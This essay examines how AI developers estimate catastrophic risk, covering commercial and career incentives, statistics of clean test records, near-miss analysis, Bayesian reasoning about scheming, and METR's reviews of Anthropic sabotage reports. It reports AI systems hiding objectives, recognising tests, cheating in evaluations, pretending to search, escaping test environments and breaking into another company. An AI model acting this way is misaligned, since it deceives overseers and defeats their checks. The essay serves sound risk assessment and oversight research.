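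The main objection is that every developer can make the same argument. Under Anthropic's new policy, developers are supposed to make a "strong argument" that their systems are safe, and Mowshowitz asks who decides whether an argument is strong enough. He writes that even readers who trust Anthropic to judge its own case may not trust OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI to judge theirs. He concedes that a government with the power to decide might abuse that power. He also points out that Anthropic promises to meet its full standard if it is well ahead, and to match competitors that have strong safeguards, but makes no promise about the most likely case, a close competitor with weaker safeguards.

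Karnofsky replies that a company with little interest in safety would drop a promise to pause as soon as it became inconvenient, so Anthropic's example would not have held such a company back. He also rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by racing but both would be better off if both stopped. An enforceable offer to stop if the others stop could solve a prisoner's dilemma, but he thinks at least some developers would refuse it.

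That claim can be tested. By mid-September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called on AI companies to slow the development of more powerful models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI had backed him, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). If they meant it, the situation is closer to a prisoner's dilemma than Karnofsky believed in February. But public support for a joint slowdown doesn't commit a company to anything until someone proposes terms and a way to check compliance. If a developer rejected workable terms and still blamed its rivals, that would show that competition was not its only reason for continuing.

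### Investors and courts

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, raising a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). A company going public in the US must first file a prospectus that describes the risks of investing. Anthropic's risk section ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, 2026).

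*Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026) quotes at length the filing's central warning that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns about advanced AI, which could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without suitable safeguards. Anthropic also told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that it might become less able to measure how well aligned they are. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

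The law gives companies a reason to include such warnings, because investors who lose money can sue if the prospectus left out an important risk. It gives them much less reason to say how likely the risk is. The central warning has no probability or time limit, so someone who puts the probability at 0.01% could sign it as easily as someone who puts it at 25%.

Critics therefore disagree about whether the prospectus is candid. Mills calls it unusually candid. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks it plays the danger down a good deal and mentions human extinction only briefly. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic wrote at length about risks to shareholders and very little about risks to everybody else. These views are compatible because a prospectus is meant to cover harm to the business, so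 a pandemic would belong in it mainly because of the resulting lawsuits and lost customers.

Shareholders may also push a developer towards lower risk estimates. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases or limit how Anthropic makes money from its best models. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless its AI learned to improve AI. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is meant to detect a very similar ability. The company therefore has a commercial reason to build such a system and, if crossing the threshold causes delay, a reason not to recognise that it has crossed it.

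OpenAI's prospectus is not public because the company filed it confidentially, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026). OpenAI now expects to sell shares in the first half of 2027. In September, Altman cited safety when he ruled out a sale in 2026. By December, OpenAI had also cut its private fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion because investors were less interested than it had expected, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports. A company could postpone a sale for either reason, so the delay alone is poor evidence of how seriously OpenAI takes the risk.

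OpenAI has a formal protection against pressure from investors. When it restructured in 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that its directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, in decisions about safety and security. The chair of its safety committee testified that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models and met no resistance. Not For Private Gain welcomes this but points out that the committee consists of part-time board members and has no publicly known dedicated staff.

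If an AI system caused serious harm, the victims' lawyers could quote an executive's earlier warnings in a lawsuit as evidence that the company knew of the danger. Company lawyers therefore have a reason to advise executives against giving a p(doom).

Legal penalties can also encourage a developer to promise less. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second safety framework to comply with California's AI safety law, which allows penalties if OpenAI breaks that framework. In its older, voluntary framework, OpenAI commits to working with outside evaluators, but in the new one it says only that it "may" seek outside input, and most of the new rules apply only to models it has released. Not For Private Gain takes this as a sign that OpenAI is not fully committed to the stricter document. But a cautious lawyer might have recommended the same wording to a company that fully intended to keep its voluntary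 promises.

### Career pressure and the OpenAI dismissals

Employees who study risk depend on their employer for pay, shares and access to the models. They can understand that some findings are unwelcome without being told. The harm to a person's career from speaking up is hard to measure because people who stay silent leave no record.

The clearest dispute about such pressure began in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not publicly describe what the three had done.

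The researchers give a different account. At OpenAI's invitation, METR was investigating the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no more details. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and the three wrote that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests.

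In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied being the source of a leak to the press and said they had followed the working norms of the time. They were mainly concerned about the effect on former colleagues. They argued that if conduct that was normal one month can lead to dismissal the next, nobody at the company knows what is allowed.

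Outsiders can't yet tell who is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting confidential information, and an employee who is supposed to talk to an outside reviewer can still share too much. The three also have reputations to defend. The written policy, the messages to METR and OpenAI's treatment of other employees who did similar things would help settle this. If colleagues had shared comparable material about less embarrassing subjects and kept their jobs, OpenAI's explanation would look much weaker.

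The dismissals could affect risk estimates even if OpenAI was justified. An employee who is unsure of the rules may answer a reviewer's question more briefly or leave out an awkward result, so the reviewer will see less evidence of danger. Staff at leading developers had spoken out before this. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition on the pace of AI development, and Evan Hubinger published his estimate of more than 10% while leading a team at Anthropic. A sharp fall in such statements after October would support the researchers' fear, though a confidential staff survey would be better evidence.

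### Reasons to state a high number

A high number attracts attention. Axios reports that Jacob Coxon's resignation post had over 110 million views within days, and that the story grew much bigger when Hubinger added his figure. A researcher who put the risk at 0.1% would probably not have reached a hundredth of that audience.

Many people accused Anthropic of "fear marketing", since it was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. The accusation has some logic, because warning that a technology could end the world implies that it is extraordinarily powerful. Customers may also trust a company more if it seems more worried than its rivals. The State of AI, a website that doubts the warnings were a stunt, accepts that talk of doom has been good for Anthropic.

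The evidence does not fit well with the theory that the warnings were a sales pitch. Coxon accused his employer of acting irresponsibly, and Hubinger wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. It would be strange for a company to advertise either claim. US rules also restrict how companies promote themselves before a share sale, so an alarming post could have caused legal trouble. Anthropic's prospectus began with economic growth and cures for diseases, and it described the danger more mildly than Hubinger had. If the company had been using fear to sell itself, it would presumably have done so with investors too. The successful sale shows that the warnings did not scare investors off, but it does not show that they attracted any.

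High estimates can also bring resources to the people who work on a danger. Karnofsky reports that Anthropic's researchers prioritized blocking attempts to get weapons advice from its models largely because the company's policy required it. Teams across the company had to help, and he is still unsure whether the result was worth the effort. A safety researcher whose budget depends on how seriously the company takes a threat has a reason to describe it as serious, while a product manager has the opposite incentive.

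Influence over regulation is a less certain benefit. Karnofsky observes that governments find it easier to require practices that some developers already follow. A developer with expensive safeguards could therefore gain if alarm led to a law that made its rivals pay for the same ones. But alarm can also lead to laws that would ruin the developer. After the September statements, Axios noted that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed banning superintelligence.

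These pressures could lead a company to describe future AI as extremely dangerous and its own current products as safe. Anthropic and its staff have published roughly this, but an honest person who expected the risk to start low and grow quickly would say the same. So the fact that these two statements suit a company's interests doesn't show that either is false.

### Who joins and who leaves

The average estimate on a team can be high or low without anyone exaggerating, because people choose where to work. Suppose that in a field of 1,000 researchers, 200 put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% and 800 put it at 1%, so the average is 4.8%. If a safety team recruits 50 of the more worried researchers and 40 of the others, its average is 11.6%, more than twice the field's.

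If 30 of the worried researchers resign in protest, the team's average falls to 7.3%. A newspaper that surveyed the team before and after might report that the experts had become less alarmed, when in fact the most alarmed had left. If the 30 then gave interviews, the public would hear more warnings while the company's surveys showed less concern.

Real teams probably have both kinds of selection. People worried about AI have encouraged talented researchers to join Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, and Coxon left the company because of similar worries. Selection makes a team's average estimate depend on recruitment as well as on evidence. That doesn't make the estimate wrong, since some people may join a safety team because they have studied the evidence. Asking people for their estimates when they apply, join and leave would help to separate the effect of recruitment from that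 of evidence.

### Misstatement, bias or disagreement

A person who states a convenient number may be lying, may have reasoned their way to it because it was convenient, or may simply believe it on the evidence. Psychologists call the second process motivated reasoning. The person is sincere, but accepts welcome evidence quickly and looks hard for flaws in the rest. The three explanations lead to different expectations:

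| What to check | Deliberate misstatement | Motivated reasoning | Honest disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private and published estimates | Differ | Match | Match |
| Cost of a finding changes, evidence stays the same | Only the published estimate moves | Both move | Neither moves |
| Treatment of unwelcome evidence | Hidden | Checked harder than welcome evidence | Checked as hard as welcome evidence |
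| Errors that come to light later | Mostly favour the person's interests | Mostly favour the person's interests | Go in both directions |

Lies are the easiest to establish if investigators can get dated internal documents, as they did at Boeing. No published document shows that an AI developer reported a low estimate of the risk from a current model while holding a high one internally. This absence is weak evidence of honesty, because few outsiders have seen developers' internal documents.

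Anthropic's one-sided follow-up to its staff survey is consistent with motivated reasoning. But the company published the first answers itself and later stopped following up, which a company determined to get a low count would probably not have done. A developer could test for this bias by giving employees the same test results, telling half the employees that the results came from their own company's model and the other half that they came from a competitor's, and asking whether the model crosses the threshold. If employees were consistently more lenient towards their own company, the evidence could not explain the difference.

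People also disagree honestly. As Mowshowitz understands it, some people at Anthropic expect alignment to be fairly easy while others there strongly disagree, although they share an employer and much of the same evidence. Most participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament had no AI company's verdict to defend, yet the specialists' and superforecasters' estimates ended far apart. Much of the disagreement about future AI would therefore probably remain without any commercial incentives.

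## How to test an estimate of an event that has not happened

An estimate can be wrong even when the developer has no incentive to distort it. Weather forecasters can check their forecasts with a scoring rule, a formula that turns each forecast and its outcome into a penalty. One common rule sets the penalty at −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Over many forecasts, stating the true rate gives the lowest average penalty.

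For rare events, the logarithmic scoring rule can take decades to identify the better forecaster. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly risk of a catastrophe at 1 in 100, another puts it at 1 in 100,000, and the first is right. After a quiet year, one without a catastrophe, the first forecaster gets a penalty of 0.01 and the second gets almost none. The second will probably stay ahead for decades, since there is a 50% chance of 69 quiet years in a row. When the catastrophe happens, the penalties are 4.6 and 11.5, a difference that outweighs nearly 700 quiet years. Because the rule identifies the better forecaster only after the catastrophe, an auditor has to test the evidence and reasoning behind the estimate until then.

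### A clean record

The simplest evidence is a series of trials without a failure. If every trial has the same chance *p* of failing and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the record leaves reasonably plausible:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If a series of independent trials produces no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of trials. If the true rate were higher than this bound, a series with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 1 in 100 therefore takes about 300 trials without a failure, and a claim of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000. Weaker claims need far fewer trials. *CORE-RL* (2026) gives an example in which 45 runs without a failure are enough for 90% confidence that the failure rate is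 below 5%.

A clean record of a given length is also less informative when the harm is rarer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers 520 test prompts, the number in AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. The table uses Kaur's formula for a reader who initially thinks two harm rates are equally likely, one twice as high as the other.

| Higher rate | Lower rate | Belief in the higher rate after 520 clean prompts |
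|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 44% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 49.9% |

The bound applies to a single trial, but a judgment about catastrophic risk usually covers a whole deployment. Suppose users will send a model a billion requests, and the developer wants to be 95% confident that the chance of even one disastrous answer is below 1%. The failure rate then has to be below about 1 in 100 billion. Showing this would take about 300 billion trials without a failure, or 300 for every request from a user.

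All of this assumes that the trials resemble one another and resemble real use. A new model can behave differently from its predecessor, so a developer that releases one every few months has to restart the count of trials or argue that the two models are alike, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4.6. Repeating a task also adds less evidence than running a new one. Suppose a developer runs 100 tasks 3,000 times each. If failures depend on the task rather than on luck, it has about 100 independent trials instead of 300,000, so the upper bound on the failure rate is 3% instead of 1 in 100,000.

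Published results often leave this unclear. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines zero and near-zero results from several AI developers. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and Google allowed between 5 and 30 attempts depending on the task. None of these counts can be used directly as *n* in the formula. A "0%" reported without a count may not mean zero failures, because it could be 0.4% rounded down.

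The same clean record can also support very different claims about real use, depending on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four steps. Testers start an AI agent at each step ten times, and it fails all 40 times. If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it could make 169 attempts in real use before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. If the agent keeps its progress, it could make only 10. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed at a step in real use than in the test, and the test can't check this.

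Testers can also miss whole types of failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes an upper limit on the chance of meeting a type that has not yet appeared. A simpler estimate divides the number of types seen exactly once by the number of trials, because if many types have appeared only once, there are probably others still to come. If 3,000 sessions with a coding assistant include 12 types of failure that each appear once, about 0.4% of future sessions will contain a new type. This partly answers Mowshowitz's objection that a company prepared for eight listed dangers knows little about unlisted ones, but it works only for failures common enough to appear in a few thousand sessions.

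### The chance that the argument is wrong

Nobody can run 300,000 trials of a catastrophe, so a figure like 1 in 100,000 nearly always comes from an argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. The full probability includes the cases where it isn't:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe | flawed) × P(flawed)

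Suppose a developer's argument gives 1 in 100,000, there is a 1% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and the risk would be 1% if it did:

0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00011, or about 1 in 9,000

More than 90% of this risk comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the developer refined its calculation until it gave 1 in a million, the total would fall only to about 1 in 9,900. The next table keeps the stated risk at 1 in 100,000 and varies the other two numbers.

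| Chance of a serious flaw | Risk if flawed: 0.1% | Risk if flawed: 1% | Risk if flawed: 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 9,100 |
| 1% | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 9,100 | 1 in 990 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,200 | 1 in 990 | 1 in 100 |

Serious flaws are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Hospitals get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though lives depend on getting them right. Errors can also be in the theory or in the model that applies it. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

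One example is a safety analysis for a particle accelerator at Brookhaven in the US. Physicists put the risk that it would create a form of matter able to destroy the Earth at less than 2 in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw. After the accelerator had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw. The safety case had relied partly on the Earth's survival of similar natural collisions, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would have been alive to observe it. Their corrected calculation gave an even lower risk, below 1 in a trillion per year, so a flaw in a safety argument doesn't always mean the risk was underestimated.

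One objection to the formula is that a flaw could also mean the true risk is lower. That is right for moderate estimates, but when the stated risk is 1 in 100,000, the true risk can be only slightly lower and could be far higher. Another objection is that every argument might be flawed, so no estimate could be low enough. Ord and colleagues answer that independent arguments reduce this problem. Suppose the example above had a second argument with its own independent 1% chance of a flaw, and that either argument alone would establish the 1 in 100,000 figure. The chance that both are flawed is only 1 in 10,000, and the total risk falls to about 1 in 91,000.

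AI developers struggle to get this benefit because their arguments tend to share assumptions. Many of Anthropic's August claims would fail together if its models could hide misconduct. A 1% chance of a flaw may also be too low. One of the four verdicts in Anthropic's February 2026 report relied on safeguards in which the company later found a gap. Four verdicts are far too few to establish a rate, but an auditor could reasonably ask a developer to defend any figure as low as 1%.

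### Near misses

Near misses provide evidence about a disaster before it happens. In 1978 the Lewis group recommended that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) analyse them, and the NRC set up a programme to do so after the Three Mile Island accident. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the method. Plant operators report certain failures, and a national laboratory screens the reports and discards about 85% of them. For the rest, analysts adjust the plant's risk model to match what happened. They count the failed equipment as failed, leave equipment that worked at its usual chance of failing, and recalculate the chance of damage to the reactor core.

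Suppose a storm cuts off a plant's outside power. The plant then needs at least one of two diesel generators, each of which fails 1 time in 100. If both fail, operators restore power in time in 9 cases out of 10. Ignoring common causes, the conditional probability of core damage after the power cut is:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

If one generator was already out for repair, the probability is 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. The lights may have only flickered in both cases, but an accident was a hundred times more likely in the second.

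The NRC also analyses faults that nobody noticed because the equipment was not needed. Suppose one generator is broken for 90 days, and the plant loses outside power about once in 50 years. The chance of a power cut in those 90 days is about 0.5%, and the fault raises the chance of core damage after a cut from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. The fault therefore adds about 5 in a million to the risk of core damage. The NRC usually calls an event a precursor if it adds at least 1 in a million, and a "significant" precursor if it adds at least 1 in 1,000. The latest significant precursor on its 2024 list dates from 2002, when the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had a damaged reactor vessel lid and faults in its emergency cooling. The NRC estimated that these problems added 6 in 1,000 to the risk.

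A simple count of incidents would miss how much they differ in risk. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 74 precursors over ten years, two of which account for about 65% of the total risk. A developer that reported 72 small incidents one year and two serious ones the next might therefore have faced more risk in the second year.

An AI version would first need an equivalent of core damage, a serious and recognisable outcome short of catastrophe. This could be a model running on computers outside its developer's control. Suppose an AI agent gets out of its test environment, as several did in 2026, and staff stop it the next day. Using invented numbers, suppose it had a 1 in 100 chance of trying to copy itself, a 1 in 20 chance of getting the copy past the network's defences, and a 1 in 5 chance of going unnoticed long enough to succeed. Multiplying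 these gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that the incident would have led to that outcome. If investigators find that monitoring was switched off that day, the chance of going unnoticed becomes 1 and the overall chance rises to 1 in 2,000.

Investigators would also need complete logs, a rule requiring developers to report incidents, and a model of each company's safeguards maintained by someone outside the release team. The NRC keeps its programme independent of licensing, has a second analyst check each result, and gives plant operators 30 days to comment on any precursor.

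The probabilities would be the hardest part to estimate, because the nuclear industry has decades of data on generators, while the 1 in 100 for an agent copying itself is a guess. Multiplying the numbers could also be misleading, because a model might attempt to escape only when monitoring was off, whereas a generator's failure isn't timed to coincide with another's. Analysts could still use the method to rank incidents and find the most important safeguards before they trusted the absolute figures.

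### Forecasts of common failures

A developer can build a track record by forecasting failures that happen often. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduced a method called Deployment Simulation. OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details and the old model's last reply, and has the unreleased model write a new one. Another AI model checks the new replies for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as lying about tool use. The share of replies with unwanted behaviour is the forecast, which OpenAI can check against real conversations after the release.

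The median error was a factor of about 1.5. If a behaviour occurs 10 times in 100,000 messages, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7. This figure includes forecasts that OpenAI made retrospectively for older models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues explain that only the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were blind. The team registered a first set of these before the release and a revised set afterwards, but before looking at the outcomes.

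For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted the rates of 11 of the 20 behaviours more accurately than a baseline that assumed no change from the previous model, but its average penalty on a logarithmic scoring rule was slightly worse. It was more useful when rates changed, and beat the baseline on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Its largest error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 messages, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software, which engineers can reduce.

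Deployment Simulation also makes it harder for models to recognise a test. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified about 5% of both real and simulated conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of traditional test conversations. This weakens one reason to distrust a clean record, which is that the model may have behaved well only because it recognised the test.

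Catastrophic failures are probably far too rare for such a simulation to detect. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to reach further by extrapolation. Instead of recording whether each request produces a harmful answer, they measure the probability that it does, even if that is one in a million. They then look at how this probability rises for the most dangerous requests as the sample grows. If one writes it as 1 in 10^*k*, then *k* tends to shrink by the same proportion each time the number of requests grows tenfold. In this invented example, *k* shrinks by a quarter:

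| Requests | *k* | Chance that the worst request succeeds | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 6 | 1 in a million | Measured |
| 10,000 | 4.5 | 1 in 32,000 | Extrapolated |
| 100,000 | 3.4 | 1 in 2,400 | Extrapolated |

When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to predict the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. They tested Claude models that are now old. They also assumed that real requests would come from the same mix as the test requests, which would be false for an attacker who learns from each failure.

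*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes another way to study rare answers. Researchers alter a model so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct for how much less likely the original model is to give each one. If the altered model gives a harmful answer 1 time in 10, and the original is 100,000 times less likely to give each of those answers, the estimated rate is 1 in a million. A few hundred samples can then produce an estimate that would otherwise require several million.

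These methods can support a claim about catastrophic risk only to the extent that the catastrophe would result from the behaviours they measure. They could help estimate how often a model gives dangerous weapons advice, but whether a user could turn that advice into an attack would need a separate estimate. They provide much less evidence about a model that behaves well until it has a rare opportunity to cause harm, because ordinary conversations would not reveal that tendency. If a developer has accurately estimated the rates of failures that happen once in 10,000 messages, that is a reason to trust its measurements at that scale, but it can't show that the developer is well calibrated about failures that happen once in a billion.

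### When the answer depends on the starting belief

A model that waits for its opportunity is scheming, which means secretly pursuing its own goals while appearing to cooperate. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that for AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything, evidence against scheming may never be strong enough for high assurance. High assurance here means a thorough argument that a company's total risk of causing an existential catastrophe is very small, perhaps below 0.25%. If companies build such AI within four years, he thinks they have less than a 20% chance of providing that argument.

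Greenblatt initially considers scheming reasonably likely in such a system. He thinks there is about a 15% chance that the evidence, including the system's design, its behaviour and experiments on deliberately misaligned models, will look quite favourable. Even then, he could imagine lowering his estimate only to about 3%. Lowering it from 3% to 0.25% would take further evidence that is about 12 times as likely if the system is safe as if it isn't. That could come from control, meaning monitoring and restrictions that work even against a scheming model. But Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps a 40% chance that a company could not achieve a tenfold reduction from control and stay competitive.

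Bayes' rule determines how the starting belief affects the estimate. One converts the starting probability into odds, divides by the strength of the evidence against the event, and converts the result back into a probability. A 25% chance is odds of 1 to 3, so evidence with a strength of 10 reduces it to odds of 1 to 30, or about 3%.

| Starting belief in scheming | After evidence with a strength of 10 | Strength needed to reach 0.25% |
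|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9% | 399 |
| 25% | 3% | 133 |
| 5% | 0.5% | 21 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 4 |

Suppose an audit never raises a false alarm and catches 70% of models with hidden misbehaviour, as Anthropic's automated auditor did when it found 7 of 10. A clean result then has a strength of 1/0.3, or about 3.3. That is almost enough for someone who starts at 1%. Someone who starts at 25% would need five independent clean audits, but the audits may not be independent, because a model that recognises one and behaves well could do the same in the other four. Kaur makes a similar mathematical argument that if a model uses a single strategy whenever it detects a test, the amount that strategy reveals limits the information available from all the tests together.

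A critic can dispute the starting belief. Someone who thinks current training methods rarely produce schemers can accept all of Greenblatt's reasoning and still reach 0.25%. Greenblatt says that other respected safety experts hold roughly similar views, and that even those two to four times more optimistic would not expect to confidently rule out scheming. But experts who chose to work on AI safety may start with unusually high estimates of the risk of scheming.

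A critic could also question the step from scheming to catastrophe. If only one in ten uncontrolled schemers would cause an existential catastrophe, a 3% chance of scheming means a 0.3% risk, which is close to Greenblatt's limit. He describes the limit as a guess and has some sympathy for a limit of 1%. Evidence with a strength of only about 3 would lower his 3% estimate to that level. These changes would help with scheming but not with his separate worry that a state could steal the model.

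Developers might also use AI to speed up the safety research. Greenblatt's optimistic calculation gives six extra years' worth of work before the most capable systems arrive. Five of those years would come from AI systems advanced enough to need their own safety argument, because a scheming model could sabotage the research.

Greenblatt also worries that safety cases distract developers from collecting evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) replies that a proper safety case requires developers to collect evidence about risk from the first design decisions until the system goes out of use. It compares this with aircraft, whose safety depends on careful engineering at every stage and not just on test flights without a crash. The reply does not address how sceptical a reader should be at the start, but the approach could help there too. For example, if a developer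 could show that its training never rewarded deception, a reader would have a reason to start below 25%.

Developers could make this disagreement easier to examine by publishing the strength of their evidence separately from their conclusion. A strength of 10 would mean that the test results are 10 times as likely if the model is safe as if it is dangerous. Outsiders could check that figure by planting hidden faults in models and counting how many the developer's tests find. Two readers who put the risk at 25% and 1% before seeing the evidence could then both accept the figure and update their estimates to about 3% and 0.1%.

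## Outside review and legal duties to report risk

Developers keep much of their evidence confidential, so outsiders cannot check it. To address this, Anthropic has let METR read unredacted reports and publish an opinion on them. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to assess catastrophic risk, but none requires them to estimate its probability.

### How METR reviewed two reports

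METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the process. METR received a draft of the report on Claude Opus 4 on 20 August 2025, and a small team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. Anthropic also gave the team a draft of its internal review, samples of data from its alignment tests, and the evidence behind its decision that the model was below a capability threshold. It let METR talk to Apollo Research, another evaluator, which had tested an early version of the model.

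METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions that METR's assessment would depend on. One was that nobody had trained the model to covertly underperform at the abilities in question. Another was that training had not penalised the model for writing down thoughts about deception, because such a penalty could teach it to leave those thoughts out of its written reasoning. METR published the list, but Anthropic's answers remain confidential.

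Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Nothing suggests that the company was hiding the mistake.

METR also wanted to check the answers with employees who had not seen them. Anthropic invited volunteers and allowed METR to contact them and other staff privately. By publication, METR had interviewed one person, whose account broadly matched the company's. One interview is a weak check because, if one in ten suitable employees knew of a discrepancy, it would have a 10% chance of reaching one of them. Ten interviews would have a 65% chance.

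METR graded its disagreements as minor, significant or critical, where a critical one would probably have changed the report's main conclusion. An earlier version of the review had 17 minor and six significant issues. Anthropic dealt with many of them, and the final version had nine minor issues, three significant ones and no critical ones. Two of the significant issues were that the model might hide bad motives, or recognise a test, without reasoning about it in writing. The third was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of certain kinds of sabotage, such as poisoning the training data of later models. METR still agreed that the risk was very low.

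The next review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR received the report on 11 February, asked more than two dozen questions and sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February. Anthropic replied with a revised report on 3 March. The next day, METR updated its review and withdrew two significant and six minor issues, but six significant ones remained. The report relied on the same four claims as Anthropic's February verdict on sabotage.

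| Claim | METR's position |
|---|---|
| A model trained by current methods is unlikely to have dangerous goals | Agrees |
| Tests found no sign of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Agrees |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests | Uncertain |
| Opus 4.6 is too weak at hidden reasoning and complex plans to do great harm | Agrees, but finds the evidence thin |
| Overall, the risk is very low but not negligible | Agrees |

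METR was uncertain whether Opus 4.6 could hide dangerous goals, because it expected that models could recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial and it knew of misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed. In its own tests, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and five in which its predecessor did, but it had not checked the two models in the same way.

METR nevertheless accepted the verdict, partly because the public had used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. It wrote that it would have been less confident otherwise. A reviewer deciding before the release would not have had that evidence, so METR's agreement in March doesn't show that the original report made a sufficient case in February.

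Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 completed a secret side task in 18% of attempts, but it privately told METR that the experiment had methodological problems and that the true rate was probably lower. METR became slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected faults.

METR published both versions of the review and recommends the earlier one because it assesses the report as Anthropic first submitted it (METR, 2026). The earlier version is more useful for judging how reliable Anthropic's reports are before outside review, but the later one is better for checking whether the current argument is sound.

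### Who controls publication

METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, so Anthropic checked both reviews before they were published. Anthropic changed nothing in the first. In the second, METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how training had changed between two models. During this pilot, Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of the whole second review. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions.

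Anthropic did not use its veto, but even an unused veto can influence a reviewer who wants the work published. Using a veto can also badly mislead readers. If a company commissioned ten reviews and blocked the two harshest, the public would see the eight milder ones and no sign of a problem. METR had some protection because Anthropic let it say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report, so people would have noticed if no review had followed.

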